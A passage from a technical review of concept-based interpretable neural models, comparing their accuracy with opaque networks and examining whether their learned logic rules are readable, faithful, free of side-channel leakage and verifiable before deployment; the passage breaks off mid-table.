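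Most of the H-CMR experiments measure how well it predicts the concepts instead, because that is the step it makes readable. The opaque comparator is then a neural network that predicts every concept straight from the input. H-CMR matched it on birds, digits, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic task, so predicting concepts from other concepts by rules didn't reduce accuracy on these four datasets. The synthetic task has noisy labels. For example, the concept "the first digit is a 1" is true for only 70% of the ones, so even a model that reads every digit correctly gets it right only about 85% of the time when zeros and ones are equally common. Other concepts are noisy versions of "exactly one of these two is true".

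### Text

On text classification, concept models are about as accurate as opaque models. De Santis and colleagues tested their 2024 rule and linear models on restaurant reviews, drug reviews, an Italian emotion dataset and texts about depression. The depression data had no concept annotations, so a language model proposed six concepts, including hopelessness and sleep disturbances.

On every dataset, the most accurate model was either a concept embedding model or one of the two readable designs, never the network without concepts. The readable designs were always the most accurate of the models a person can read. De Santis and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

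As with the birds, a large pretrained model did much of the difficult work before any of the competing models started. The texts first went through Mixtral 8x7B, a large language model used without fine-tuning, and small networks then worked on its output. The network without concepts was a few layers on top of a text encoder, and it's not obvious that a fully fine-tuned language model would also lose.

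### Predicting numbers

Conjunctions can't predict a quantity, so De Santis and colleagues left both reasoners out when they compared models on regression in 2026. Linear equations and other formulas can, and this gives the most detailed comparison with opaque models. There were four tasks:

- Sprites: the target is a formula, exp(sin(2πx) + cos(2πy)), of a white shape's position in the picture.
- Pendulum: the target is the horizontal position of the ball, which runs from 2 to 18.
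- Digit arithmetic: an image shows two digits and one of the four arithmetic operators, and the target is the result.
- Word problems: short arithmetic problems in English, from the four most common types in a public collection of about 3,300.

The table shows the average size of the error, so lower is better. "True formulas" is a model that received the correct formulas in advance and only had to read the concepts and pick the right formula.

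| Model | Sprites | Pendulum | Digit arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 0.93 | 0.14 | 2.12 | 0.79 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.88 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| LICEM (a new equation for each input) | 0.90 | 0.77 | 1.55 | 0.74 |
| A few linear equations | 1.13 | 3.04 | 2.74 | 2.63 |
| A few discovered formulas | 1.02 | 0.33 | 2.92 | 1.33 |
| True formulas | 0.90 | 0.24 | 2.67 | 1.00 |

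LICEM beats the network without concepts on three of the four tasks and is far behind it on the pendulum. The models that choose from a short fixed list are behind the network on all four. On word problems, for instance, the discovered formulas have an error of 1.33 against 0.79. (On the pendulum, the experiment with different sets of operators gave the same design an error of 0.46, not 0.33, so there's some variation between runs.)

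Even the true formulas do worse than the network without concepts on everything but the sprites. No formula could be better, so the remaining error must come from earlier steps, where the model misreads a digit or picks the wrong operation. These mistakes can cause large errors in arithmetic. If the model reads 9 × 3 as 9 × 8, it is off by 45, whereas a network trained only on the result can limit its error by predicting a number in between. LICEM can probably do this too, by adjusting its weights.

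The same comparison includes opaque label predictors, which are small neural networks that replace the formulas and take concept values as input. In many of the classification and regression tasks, these were no more accurate than the readable versions. So when the form of the formula suits the task, an opaque label predictor adds little, and most of the accuracy that a concept model loses is due to the concept values or the choice of formula.

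## Do the learned rules match known truths, and can people read them?

A reasoner can predict labels accurately with false or meaningless rules, so accuracy doesn't show whether the rules are true or make sense. Researchers can check the rules directly on the few tasks where they know the right ones, such as adding two digits.

### Recovering rules that people already know

On exclusive-or, Barbiero and colleagues found that the Deep Concept Reasoner wrote the four correct rules, one for each combination of the two concepts. On pairs of handwritten digits, it recovered all 100 correct rules of addition without labels for the individual digits. It wrote only one false rule, which occurred once.

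They report these rules with an "error rate", which measures how often the rounded rule, the one a person reads, gives a different label from the fuzzy rule that the model ran. A false rule can still have an error rate of zero if its rounded and fuzzy versions give the same wrong label. The evidence that the rules are true comes from comparing them with the known answers.

For the Trigonometry task, the rules listed as true are doubtful. The label depends only on the first two of the three hidden numbers, but the listed rules are "all three are positive" for one label and "none is positive" for the other. The reasoner's rules match these, so the comparison treats them as correct even though they include an irrelevant condition on the third number. The listed rules may be left over from the earlier task by Mahinpei and colleagues, in which the label depended on all three concepts.

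Barbiero and colleagues also use the rules to explain mistakes. They list four Trigonometry examples that the reasoner got wrong and attribute the errors to misread concepts. But in all four, the first concept is absent and the second is present. This combination doesn't determine the label, so the reasoner could have failed even if it had read every concept correctly.

In a fifth mistake, from exclusive-or, the reasoner treated both concepts as absent and wrote the correct rule for that case, but its prediction didn't match the label. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the label was wrong. A misread concept seems likelier, perhaps because a number was close to the threshold of 0.5, since a formula computes both the concepts and the labels in that dataset from the same two numbers. A person can use the rule to see where to look for the mistake, but not to check whether the concept values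 were right.

Nobody knows the true rules for the molecules, so the researchers looked for harmful chemical groups in the learned rules. Many rules for "causes mutations" include phenols and dimethylamines, which can be highly toxic in combination. This is weak evidence, since not all toxic substances cause mutations. The rules also include almost half of the 30 concepts on average, so some rules would contain a harmful group by chance.

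The Concept-based Memory Reasoner did at least as well on tasks whose correct rules are known. Debot and colleagues report that it found every correct rule for the digit sums in all three training runs. On the coloured digits, where the labels are "even" and "odd", it learned one rule for each digit, and the rules were the same in all three runs. The rule for 2, for example, requires a 2, rules out the other nine digits and treats red and green as irrelevant.

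The small rulebook probably helped the model learn rules that cover both colours. It could learn at most six rules for "even", but there are ten combinations of an even digit and a colour, so some rules had to apply to both. With ten rules available, training should favour separate rules for a red 2 and a green 2, because the prototype term in the objective rewards rules that describe their examples closely.

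Even without the concepts for 0 and 1, the memory reasoner found all 36 rules for digit sums from 11 to 18, since those sums never involve a 0 or a 1. For the sums 0, 1 and 2, it learned the same rule, that neither image contains a digit from 2 to 9. Only the selector distinguishes these three sums, so the rule adds little to the selector's choice of label.

### How long the rules are

Barbiero and colleagues measured the average number of concepts per rule and compared it with that of a decision tree trained on the same kind of concept values.

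| Task | Concepts available | Deep Concept Reasoner | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Trigonometry | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Dot | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Faces | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Molecules | 30 | 13.57 | 4.84 |

On the three synthetic tasks, the rules include every concept. Such a rule can be true of an input only if it lists each concept's value in that input, so it just restates those values and adds a label. This is unavoidable for exclusive-or, since no shorter conjunction is correct. For Dot, the concepts don't determine the label, so listing their values can't explain it.

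De Santis and colleagues give the example of a restaurant reviewer who loved the food but felt rushed because it came so quickly. Their rule model, which works like the Deep Concept Reasoner, correctly predicts a positive review but gives the rule "good food and not good service", and people wouldn't normally define a good restaurant that way. Their linear model gives a better explanation, with a weight of +1 on "good food" and none on service.

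When the reviewer also complains about noise, the rule model wrongly switches to a negative prediction, with the rule "good food and not good service and not good noise". De Santis and colleagues consider this reasonable despite the error. But the rule repeats all the concept values the reader already had and doesn't show why one more complaint outweighed the good food.

The molecule rules are long for a different reason: they draw on 30 concepts, and the reasoner gives many of them similar relevance. Barbiero and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because the decision tree's rules are shorter but less accurate. They also suggest that a complex rule may reflect human limits rather than a fault in the model. However, the concepts are unnamed clusters of atoms, so a person reading a rule has to look at example molecules for each of about 14 conditions. One cluster centres on a carbon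 atom, which nearly every organic molecule contains.

The longest rules are in the memory reasoner's rulebook for birds. The printed rule for the sooty albatross lists 19 features, including grey wings, a black throat and a hooked seabird bill, and reads like an entry in a field guide. But Debot and colleagues leave negated concepts out of the printed rules to save space. This rule has no irrelevant concepts, so the other 93 of the 112 concepts must be negated, and the model checks all 112. The rule for the Laysan albatross lists nine features and marks about 25 as irrelevant, which leaves more than 70 negated.

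The printed sooty albatross rule shows about a sixth of the full rule's conditions. The unprinted conditions matter because any of them can make the rule false. The encoder mispredicts features often enough that a rule with 112 conditions would rarely be true of a real photo, even one of a sooty albatross.

### Stability and counterfactuals

People are unlikely to trust an explanation that changes when the input barely changes. Barbiero and colleagues added small random changes to inputs, kept only those that did not change the prediction, and measured how much each concept's importance shifted. The table gives the sum of these shifts over changes of increasing size, so 0 means the explanation never changed.

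| Method | Exclusive-or | Trigonometry | Dot | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.165 | 0.000 |
| LIME | 0.984 | 0.013 | 0.592 | 1.900 |
| ReLU network | 0.939 | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.995 |
| Decision tree | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logistic regression | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

LIME explains one prediction of an opaque model, here XGBoost, by fitting a simple model around that input. People can interpret the ReLU network one input at a time. The decision tree and logistic regression get zeros automatically because each uses the same rules or weights for every input.

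The reasoner is far more stable than LIME, but its zeros may be partly due to the settings. With the constant τ at 100, every concept should be almost fully relevant for every input, which leaves little room for the importances to change. A rule that always names every concept is perfectly stable but doesn't show which concepts matter. On Dot, the uncertainty of ±0.614 is too large to determine whether the reasoner is more or less stable than the ReLU network. The test didn't include faces or birds.

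For the counterfactual test, the researchers inverted concepts in the order of importance each method gave them and tracked the model's confidence in its original answer. A low number means confidence fell quickly, so the explanation pointed to the right concepts.

| Method | Exclusive-or | Trigonometry | Dot | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 0.344 | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.705 |
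| Decision tree | 0.339 | 0.395 | 0.443 | 0.185 |
| Logistic regression | 0.992 | 0.451 | 0.530 | 0.347 |
| ReLU network | 0.622 | 0.469 | 0.448 | 0.279 |
| LIME | 0.674 | 0.424 | 0.450 | 0.249 |
| XGBoost | 0.680 | 0.739 | 0.804 | 0.924 |

The reasoner has the lowest value on two of the four datasets, not three as Barbiero and colleagues write, because the decision tree is slightly lower on exclusive-or. Most of the uncertainties are around ±0.4, so the small differences mean little.

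On the molecules, the only real data in the test, the reasoner does worse than every other method except XGBoost. Barbiero and colleagues call its confidence "a bit higher" than that of the interpretable models, but it is two to four times as high. They attribute this to the rules giving equal relevance to a larger set of concepts. Inverting one concept then changes little, so the long rules are hard to use as well as hard to read.

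### Can a person predict the output?

Rule length and stability are indirect measures of readability. In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025), Barbiero proposes a more direct test, modelled on the Turing test. Under this test, a system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. In his example, Donald Duck has lost the manual for his thermostat. Donald turns the wheel to 6 and ends up sweating, so he guesses that higher settings mean more heat. He then correctly predicts that 4 will be comfortable.

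The formal version compares two routes from an input to an answer. The model can compute its output, which the person then translates into their own terms. Or the person can translate the input into their own terms first and work out the answer themselves. The model is interpretable to that person if both routes agree for every input:

translate( model(x) ) = person( translate(x) )

In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call a model partly interpretable if a person's conclusion matches the model's for only some inputs. For a banana, the model might compute a 1 that stands for "banana", and a person who reads "yellow, not round" would match it by also concluding "banana". They also stress that interpretability depends on the person. A mechanic can predict what a car will do in cases where its driver can't.

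Checking this directly takes too long. Agreement on the training examples guarantees nothing about new inputs, so a full check has to cover every possible input, and n yes-or-no variables have 2^n combinations. A black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels already has 2^100, or about 10^30. (The paper says this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but with about 10^80 atoms, that would take roughly 270 pixels.)

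Concepts are meant to shrink the table. If the label depends on the image only through the concepts, two images with the same concept values must get the same label, so one check covers both. The number of rows then depends on the number of concepts, and three yes-or-no concepts such as "soft, round, yellow" need only eight rows. The paper proves that this works if the concepts preserve the information in the input that matters for the label and the translation preserves the concepts' meaning.

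Both conditions are hard to meet. The first fails because real concept sets are incomplete, which is largely why these reasoners exist. The second can fail because a model could give concepts the wrong meaning, using its "zero" concept for ones and its "one" concept for zeros, and still label every digit correctly as even or odd. The paper calls for an alignment step, such as training on concept labels, to prevent this.

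Concepts don't always make the table small, either. The 112 bird concepts allow 2^112 combinations, about 4,000 times as many as the 10 × 10 image allows. A person can predict the label without such a table only if the function from concepts to label is simple. Barbiero cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle seven variables at once, plus or minus two. The estimate is about short-term memory, and a printed rule doesn't have to be memorised, but 112 conditions are still too many.

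His remedy is to split a complicated system into simple parts and use one at a time. He imagines a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works each day, and a light that shows which one. The memory reasoner is one of his examples, where the rules correspond to the knobs and the selector to the light.

The comparison leaves out that someone who has only the concept values can't tell which rule the selector will choose, since the choice can depend on anything in the photo. In the digit sums without the concepts for 0 and 1, the remaining concepts allow at most about 82% accuracy, while the memory reasoner is right 94.65% of the time. A person working from those concepts can match the model's answer on at most about 82% of pairs where both are right, plus the roughly 5% where the model is wrong. They would therefore mispredict the model on at least one pair in eight, even if they knew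 every rule.

With all 20 digit concepts, the same model is easy to predict. Its selector receives only the concept values, and a person who adds the two digits will match its answer on about 97% of pairs.

The Deep Concept Reasoner is harder to forecast on new inputs because it has no fixed set of rules for people to learn. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* makes this point about any model whose parameters depend on the input, and recommends a fixed memory so that the set of possible rules is at least finite. Once the reasoner has written a rule, anyone can work out the label from it. This is useful for checking the calculation, but it isn't forecasting, because the model has already processed the input.

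Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) that being able to predict a model's output is essential but not enough, because a person might do so without understanding how the model works. They add three requirements: the model should discard details that don't matter for the task, its concepts should mean what people mean by them, and it should take a form the user can reason about. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) includes bounded reasoning, concept alignment and formal interaction among its premises. The sooty albatross rule is too long to meet these standards.

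### Has anyone tested the rules on people?

No published user study seems to have tested the rules of either reasoner. The experiments on both rely on known rules and numerical measures, and the researchers themselves judged the example rules to be sensible. De Santis and colleagues say they had not yet run a user study to confirm that their rules and equations are easy to use.

The nearest evidence concerns SELOR, which also generates a logic rule for each input, picking the conditions one after another by weight. *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022) describes a study in which people compared its explanations with those of LIME and SENN, a network that generates a weight for each of its concepts, and marked which were good and which was best. The researchers hid the numerical scores of LIME and SENN so that the formats looked alike. They also dropped the option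 of choosing several best explanations, because participants found it unclear when two were equally good. The study shows which explanations people like, but someone can like a rule and still be unable to predict what the model will do next.

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) comes closer to Barbiero's test. In this study, 125 participants recruited online recognised concepts in images and predicted a model's output. Each group saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example images. The study puts the upper limit for a useful explanation at 32 concepts or fewer. Its explanations were weighted sums, so the limit may be different for logic rules, where one failed condition decides the answer. The molecule rules, with about 14 conditions, would fall within the 32-concept limit, and so would the albatross rule, but only in its printed form.

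## Is the rule really the reason for the label?

A person can compare a rule with the photo and agree with every condition, and the rule may still not be why the model output "banana". "Because of the rule" can mean that running this rule on these concept values gives this label, or that the concepts explain why the model ran this rule and not another. People who call an explanation faithful could mean either.

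The claim about the calculation is true of both reasoners by construction and needs no experiment, because neither has any other way to produce the label. Barbiero and colleagues rely on this when they write that running the rule gives the user "full knowledge and control" over the step from concepts to label.

The claim about the choice of rule doesn't follow, because the networks that write or pick the rule can usually use information about the photo that the concept values leave out.

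### One polarity decides the banana

The ripe banana from earlier had concept values of 0.7 for "soft", 0.2 for "round" and 0.9 for "yellow". The networks gave "round" a polarity of 0.1, and the score was 0.8. Suppose the polarity network had instead output 0.9 for "round" and everything else had stayed the same.

| | Polarity of "round" is 0.1 | Polarity of "round" is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | yellow and not round | yellow and round |
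| Filtered literal for "soft" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Filtered literal for "round" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Filtered literal for "yellow" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score for "banana" | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The concept values are identical in both columns, but the model accepts the fruit in one and rejects it in the other. The only difference is a number that a neural network computed from an embedding people can't interpret.

With hard concept values, exactly one of the rules "yellow" and "not yellow" is true for any fruit, so a network that can write both rules can give the fruit either label by choosing between them.

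One reply is that a readable rule for each input is enough. Barbiero and colleagues argue along these lines when they use rules to explain mistakes. If the model rejects a real banana using the rule "yellow and round", a person can see that the rule has the wrong shape. This is useful for debugging, and an opaque label predictor provides no such rule. But it helps only when the rule looks wrong and somebody checks it. The rule also doesn't show what the model would have done with a slightly rounder fruit, because the networks might have written a different rule for that one.

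Even a sensible-looking rule may not show why the model chose the label. In their 2025 study of side channels, Debot and Marra imagine a Deep Concept Reasoner with five concepts, all present in the input, that writes a rule requiring all five. The rule is true and the label is right, but a rule requiring only the first two concepts would have given the same label, and so would a rule with no conditions. With no conditions, the network that wrote the rule would have decided the label without the concepts. A reader can't tell from the five-concept rule how close the model was to doing that.

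### Getting more right than the concepts allow

The synthetic task Dot gives evidence that the choice of rule conveys the answer in practice. Its label is whether two hidden arrows point within 90 degrees of each other, but its concepts compare them only with reference arrows. If the reference arrows lie along one line, the concepts show only which half of the plane each hidden arrow points into. Two random arrows are within 90 degrees of each other 75% of the time if they point into the same half, and 25% of the time if they point into opposite halves. The best possible guess from the concept values is therefore right 75% of the time, so a model that always applies the same rule cannot do better.

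Two yes-or-no concepts have only four combinations, so a decision tree can already compute this best guess. The Deep Concept Reasoner's rules run on the same concept values, yet it did much better on Dot than the readable models. The extra accuracy must therefore come from how it chooses the rule.

The reasoner's rules for Dot name both concepts, so only four rules are possible, and exactly one of them matches any given input. The networks have to write the matching rule to accept an input and one of the other three to reject it, so the polarity of the concepts in the rule encodes the label. For example, two inputs with both concepts present can get opposite labels if the networks write "both present" for one and "the first present and the second absent" for the other.

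Barbiero and colleagues count this use of the embeddings as a strength of the design, and for accuracy it is one.

### Three rules that fit any classifier

For the memory reasoner there is a proof. Debot and colleagues show that it can imitate any yes-or-no classifier, whatever concepts it has. They state the theorem for more than three rules, but the proof needs only three: a rule with no conditions, a rule that requires every concept to be present, and a rule that requires every concept to be absent. The selector works through the cases like this:

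| Label the selector wants | Concept values | Rule it picks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | No conditions | Always true |
| 0 | At least one below 0.5 | Every concept present | That concept pulls the product below 0.5 |
| 0 | All 0.5 or higher | Every concept absent | No factor is above 0.5, so the product is low |

The selector is a neural network, and a large enough neural network can learn any classifier. So the memory reasoner can in theory be as accurate as a network without concepts, even if its concepts have nothing to do with the task. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that a selector with these three rules is just a stand-in for the label.

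Two rules are enough for the selector to decide the label itself. Suppose the rulebook for "apple" contains only "red" and "not red". Exactly one of them is true of any object, so the selector can accept a red apple by picking "red" and reject a red ball by picking "not red". This version is harder to spot than the one in the proof.

A rule with no conditions is an obvious warning sign, whereas "red" and "not red" look like knowledge about red and green apples.

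With hard concept values, the selector can change the model's decision about a label only when some of the label's rules are true of the input and others are false. If all the rules are true, the model accepts the input whichever rule the selector picks, and if all are false, it rejects it. You can therefore tell from the rulebook how much the selector can affect predictions.

### What the learned rulebooks contain

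Training can also produce the construction in the proof. The memory reasoner stayed accurate on the faces even with a single concept. For each of the three labels, it learned a rule with no conditions and two rules that between them can always produce a "no". With one concept, the conditions of those two rules can only be that the concept is present and that it is absent. The rulebooks for the three labels therefore contain the same rules, and only the selector distinguishes the labels. Debot and colleagues agree that these rules aren't meaningful, and say that one concept leaves the model little else to learn.

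Using more concepts doesn't necessarily stop the selector from determining the label. The rulebook for restaurant reviews uses 12 concepts, but for both "positive" and "negative" it contains a rule with no conditions and at least one rule that requires the food to be both good and bad. The selector can therefore give either label to any review.

One of the rules for "positive" requires bad food, service that isn't good, and no information about noise. Two of the rules for "negative" each have the same three conditions plus one about ambience. Any review that satisfies either of those negative rules also satisfies the positive one, so its concept values fit both labels and the selector's choice determines the label. The positive rule presumably describes real reviews by forgiving customers, but it doesn't explain why those reviews were positive.

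The digit sums without the concepts for 0 and 1 are the clearest case, because the right answer is known. The rule "there is a 3 and no other digit from 2 to 9" appears in the rulebook for a sum of 4, where it covers 1 + 3, and also in the rulebook for a sum of 3, where it covers 0 + 3.

| Pair | Visible concepts | Rule picked for "the sum is 3" | Rule picked for "the sum is 4" |
|---|---|---|---|
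| 3 and 0 | Only a 3 | "a 3" (true) | "a 4" or "2 and 2" (false) |
| 3 and 1 | Only a 3 | "a 2" (false) | "a 3" (true) |

Both pairs have the same concept values and the same rulebook but opposite labels. On pairs that contain a 0 or a 1, a model that uses only the concepts is right at most half the time. Based on its overall accuracy, the memory reasoner gets at least 85% of these pairs right, even if all its errors fall on them.

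Some rules in this rulebook, such as "3 and 5" for a sum of 0, are there only to be false. The rules for sums from 11 to 18 are all correct, so they give much better reasons. A 9 and an 8 always add up to 17, so those concepts are sufficient for that answer. The selector could still wrongly reject this pair by picking a different rule, but it can't make the model output 17 for a pair with another sum unless the encoder misreads a digit. "Yellow and not round" is a weaker reason, because courgettes satisfy it too. How good a reason a rule gives depends on whether anything without the label also satisfies it, and a person has to know the subject to judge that.

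### Two ways to restrain the selector

Debot and colleagues address the problem of meaningless rules with the prototype regulariser, a training term that rewards rules for describing the examples that select them. But the apple rulebook with only "red" and "not red" satisfies it perfectly. Red apples select "red" and green apples select "not red", so each rule describes its examples. Red balls select "not red", which is false of them, so the model rejects them, and the regulariser ignores negative examples. Training has nothing left to improve, even though the selector makes every decision. The regulariser pushes a rule to describe the inputs it accepts, but that description need not be the reason for accepting them.

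The other restraint is to show the selector only hard concept values, as Debot and colleagues did for the full digit sums, so that nothing else about the photo can affect the label. Debot and Marra object that this doesn't make the choice of rule readable. A neural network still makes that choice, and with rules such as "red" and "not red" it could compute any function of the concepts by choosing between them, while the rules did nothing useful. They add that a side channel is uninterpretable even in a simple form, such as a logic rule, because nobody has given its content a meaning.

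If the concepts already contain everything relevant to the label, removing all concept information from the selector would leave it choosing rules at random, and accuracy would drop sharply.

### Turning the side channel off

Rulebooks show what a selector could do. To measure how much a trained model actually depends on its side channel, Debot and Marra run it twice on each input. The first run is normal. In the second, they replace whatever travels through the side channel with something that doesn't depend on the input, so that only the concept values can affect the label. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same label:

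score = (inputs with the same label in both runs) / (all inputs)

A score of 100% means that removing the side channel never changes a label. It doesn't mean the labels are correct, because the score isn't based on the true labels.

The score needs a baseline to be meaningful. If a label is true of 80% of photos, an impaired second run that always answers yes will agree with an accurate first run about 80% of the time. The estimate is also less precise than Debot and Marra suggest. In their example, a score of 60% on 1,000 test inputs has a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 62%. The inequality they use gives about 55.7% to 64.3%, and an interval as narrow as theirs would require roughly 4,600 inputs.

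The result depends heavily on what is substituted in the second run. The simplest choice is the average over the training data, but this can make a memory reasoner's rules appear useless even when they are all correct. Suppose it has learned the four correct rules for a sum of 3, and the selector's average weight on each is 0.25. For the pair 1 and 2, only one rule is true, so the score is 0.25 and the model wrongly predicts that the sum is not 3. Debot and Marra therefore have the memory reasoner run all its rules in the second run and accept the input if any of them is true. With the correct rules, this gives the right sum every time.

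When a model's side channel is a vector, such as a concept embedding, the average may be a vector that never occurred in training, and the labels could change partly for that reason. A model that ignored the side channel would still give the same labels, so a low score does show dependence on the side channel, though the score may exaggerate the amount.

They tested five designs on the digit sums and on the celebrity faces, with male, young and attractive as labels. Two of the five use opaque label predictors: the concept embedding model, and a residual model that feeds concept values and an extra vector to a neural network. The others are the Deep Concept Reasoner, the memory reasoner and a linear version of the residual model. All of them used hard concepts. Debot and Marra plot the scores instead of listing them, and their verdicts on the digit sums come to this:

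| Model | Trained only for accuracy | Trained also to be independent |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque label predictors | Accurate but dependent | Accurate and independent |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | Accurate but dependent | One or the other, never both |
| Memory reasoner | Accurate but dependent | One or the other, never both |
| Memory reasoner with decision-tree rules | Not the point of this variant | Nearly perfect on both |

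The opaque models used their side channels even though the digit concepts are enough to determine the sum. Training for accuracy does not favor concepts over a side channel that works equally well.

The readable models have a different problem, because their side channel can do part of the logic as well as supply missing facts. Without its side channel, the Deep Concept Reasoner has one fixed conjunction of conditions per label, which Debot and Marra class as no more powerful than a weighted sum. A single conjunction can't accept all ten pairs of digits that add up to 9 and reject every other pair. The reasoner gets around this by using the side channel to write a different conjunction for each pair. Debot and Marra illustrate the problem with exclusive-or, which a weighted sum of the two concepts can't compute. The side channel can supply "the first and not the second" and "the second and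 not the first" as ready-made numbers, and the predictor only has to add them.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a final layer with too little capacity can cause leakage, because training compensates by packing extra information into the concept values. So making the label predictor simpler and more readable can make the rest of the model harder to interpret.

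The memory reasoner should have avoided this problem, since its rulebook can express addition. To make it use rules for addition, Debot and Marra trained decision trees on the true concepts and sums, added the trees' rules for each sum to the rulebook, and left the model to learn three more rules itself.

Debot and Marra's 2025 result for the original memory reasoner probably doesn't apply to the rulebooks from 2024. They switched the prototype regulariser off in all their runs, because they see it as a setting that a person adjusts to get rules of a preferred length. Without it, nothing discourages a rule with no conditions, and a single rule of that kind makes the second run accept everything. In 2024, with the regulariser on, the memory reasoner learned the correct pairs for every sum in all three training runs. Running all of those rules at once would give the right sums without any selector.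 Debot and Marra also changed the Deep Concept Reasoner, replacing the competition for relevance with a plain sigmoid so that they didn't have to tune τ.

### A penalty for depending on it

To address this, Debot and Marra add a weighted penalty to the training objective for every difference between the two runs. They also let the model learn the fixed substitute for the side channel instead of using an average.

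The banana and the courgette have the same concept values, so with the side channel off the model gives them the same probability p of being a banana. If the full model gives the banana 1 and the courgette 0, turning the side channel off changes these answers by 1 − p and p, which add up to 1 whatever p is. The model can reduce the penalty only by moving its two answers closer together, and once they are equal it gets one of the fruits wrong. When the concepts are incomplete, the model therefore has to lose accuracy to become independent of the side channel.

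The penalty may reduce accuracy only slightly. Debot and Marra give figures for one case, the linear residual model on the faces, where accuracy was 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The weights changed far more. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed numbers from the side channel, whereas with it the largest belonged to concepts such as grey hair.

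But 84.75% is the accuracy of the best penalised model, and picking the best one tends to make the loss in accuracy look small. That model isn't a logic reasoner either, and Debot and Marra leave the effect of the penalty on learned rules to future work. On the digit sums without 0 and 1, the concepts allow at most about 82% accuracy, so a fully independent memory reasoner would lose at least 12 points.

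A model can use its concepts heavily and still get much of its answer from elsewhere. Other researchers have tried to make models use their concepts more, and Debot and Marra adapted two of these methods for the residual model on the faces. One randomly blanks the side channel during training, and the other trains a separate prediction from the concepts and lets the side channel add to it. Both raised independence less than the penalty did.

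### Leakage as extra accuracy

Another way to detect a side channel needs only the model's accuracy. By this definition, a model leaks if it does better than any model could with the true concept values alone, and the amount of leakage is the difference:

leakage = model's accuracy − best accuracy possible from the true concepts

This is simple, and it is conclusive when the best possible accuracy is known. The memory reasoner leaks at least 12 points of accuracy on the digit sums without 0 and 1, and the digit classifier that Mahinpei and colleagues trained on two useless concepts leaks 19.

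The measure misses any model that uses its side channel without needing it. If the concepts determine the label, the best possible accuracy is 100% and the leakage is zero by definition, even for a model that ignores its concepts completely. The measure can also come out too low when the encoder makes mistakes. A model might lose ten points by misreading concepts and win them back through the side channel, and the difference would be zero. The two measures can therefore disagree:

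| Memory reasoner on the digit sums | Leakage measured by accuracy | Agreement with the side channel off |
|---|---|---|
| Without the concepts for 0 and 1 | At least 12 points | At most about 87% |
| All concepts, no regulariser | 0 | Low |
| All concepts, decision-tree rules | 0 | Nearly 100% |

The two runs can agree on at most about 87% of pairs, because they can both be right on at most about 82% and can share a wrong answer only on the 5% where the full model is wrong.

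Almudévar and colleagues use a stricter standard, which concerns what a representation contains, whether or not the model uses it. A representation of "round" passes only if, once you know whether the fruit is round, seeing the photo wouldn't help you predict the representation any better. To train for this, they add a small network that predicts each representation from its concept alone and penalise the difference between the prediction and the actual representation.

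They developed this for concept bottlenecks, but its effect on the Deep Concept Reasoner is easy to work out. If the embedding of "round" held only whether the fruit is round, the polarity network would give "round" the same polarity for every fruit with the same value for that concept. The banana and the courgette would get the same rule and the same score. The concepts would then be the whole reason for the label, but the model would again confuse the two fruits.

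## Can the rules be checked before deployment?

Someone who deploys a fruit-sorting model might require that it never output "apple" when the concept "blue" is present. Nobody can verify this in advance for the Deep Concept Reasoner, because its networks write the rule only when a photo arrives. Testing a thousand photos shows the rules for those photos, but the next photo may get a new one.

A small program can still check each rule as it appears. It could withhold the label "apple" whenever the rule lacks "not blue". A simpler program could withhold the label whenever the encoder detects blue, and that filter would also work for an opaque label predictor. But a filter sometimes leaves the user without an answer, which is a problem for a car that has to decide whether to brake. A check before deployment shows whether this can happen and leaves time to change the rulebook.

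The Concept-based Memory Reasoner's rules can be checked before deployment because its rulebook is fixed after training. Nobody can predict which rule the selector will pick, but it can only pick from that rulebook. In his lecture, Barbiero asks whether a property holds whichever rule the selector picks. If it does, it holds for every possible photo.

Debot and colleagues write that this sets their model apart from existing ones, where such checks can happen only at prediction time. That is a bit too strong, since anyone can also check a decision tree in advance if it runs on hard concept values. Even an opaque label predictor can be checked if it receives only a few hard concepts. With 12 concepts, a computer can try all 4,096 possible inputs. But those predictors have no side channel. The rulebook lets us prove properties of a model whose labels also depend on information outside the concepts.

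### Turning a rulebook into a formula

Debot and colleagues turn the rulebook for a label into one formula of propositional logic so that a program can check it. Such a formula joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". For example, the rulebook for "apple" might have two rules, "red" and "red and not square".

1. Start from the general description of the model: the label is true if and only if the selector picks some rule and that rule is true.
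2. Fill in the roles. In the rule "red", the concept "square" is irrelevant, so its condition is always true and drops out. In the other rule "square" is negative, so its condition becomes "not square".
3. Give each rule a selection variable, which is true if the selector picks that rule. Call them s1 for "red" and s2 for "red and not square".
4. Require exactly one selection variable to be true.

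The result is:

(exactly one of s1, s2) and (apple ⇔ (s1 and red) or (s2 and red and not square))

With two rules, "exactly one" is the same as exclusive-or. With three variables, a chain of exclusive-ors is also true when all three are true, so a longer rulebook needs a different encoding. One encoding requires at least one selection variable to be true and forbids any two from being true together. For 20 rules, it forbids 190 pairs.

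The formula doesn't describe how the selector chooses. The selection variables are free, so it covers everything that any selector could do. A property follows from the formula if no combination of values makes the formula true and the property false. For two concepts and two rules, all the combinations fit in a small table:

| Object | Selector picks "red" | Selector picks "red and not square" |
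|---|---|---|
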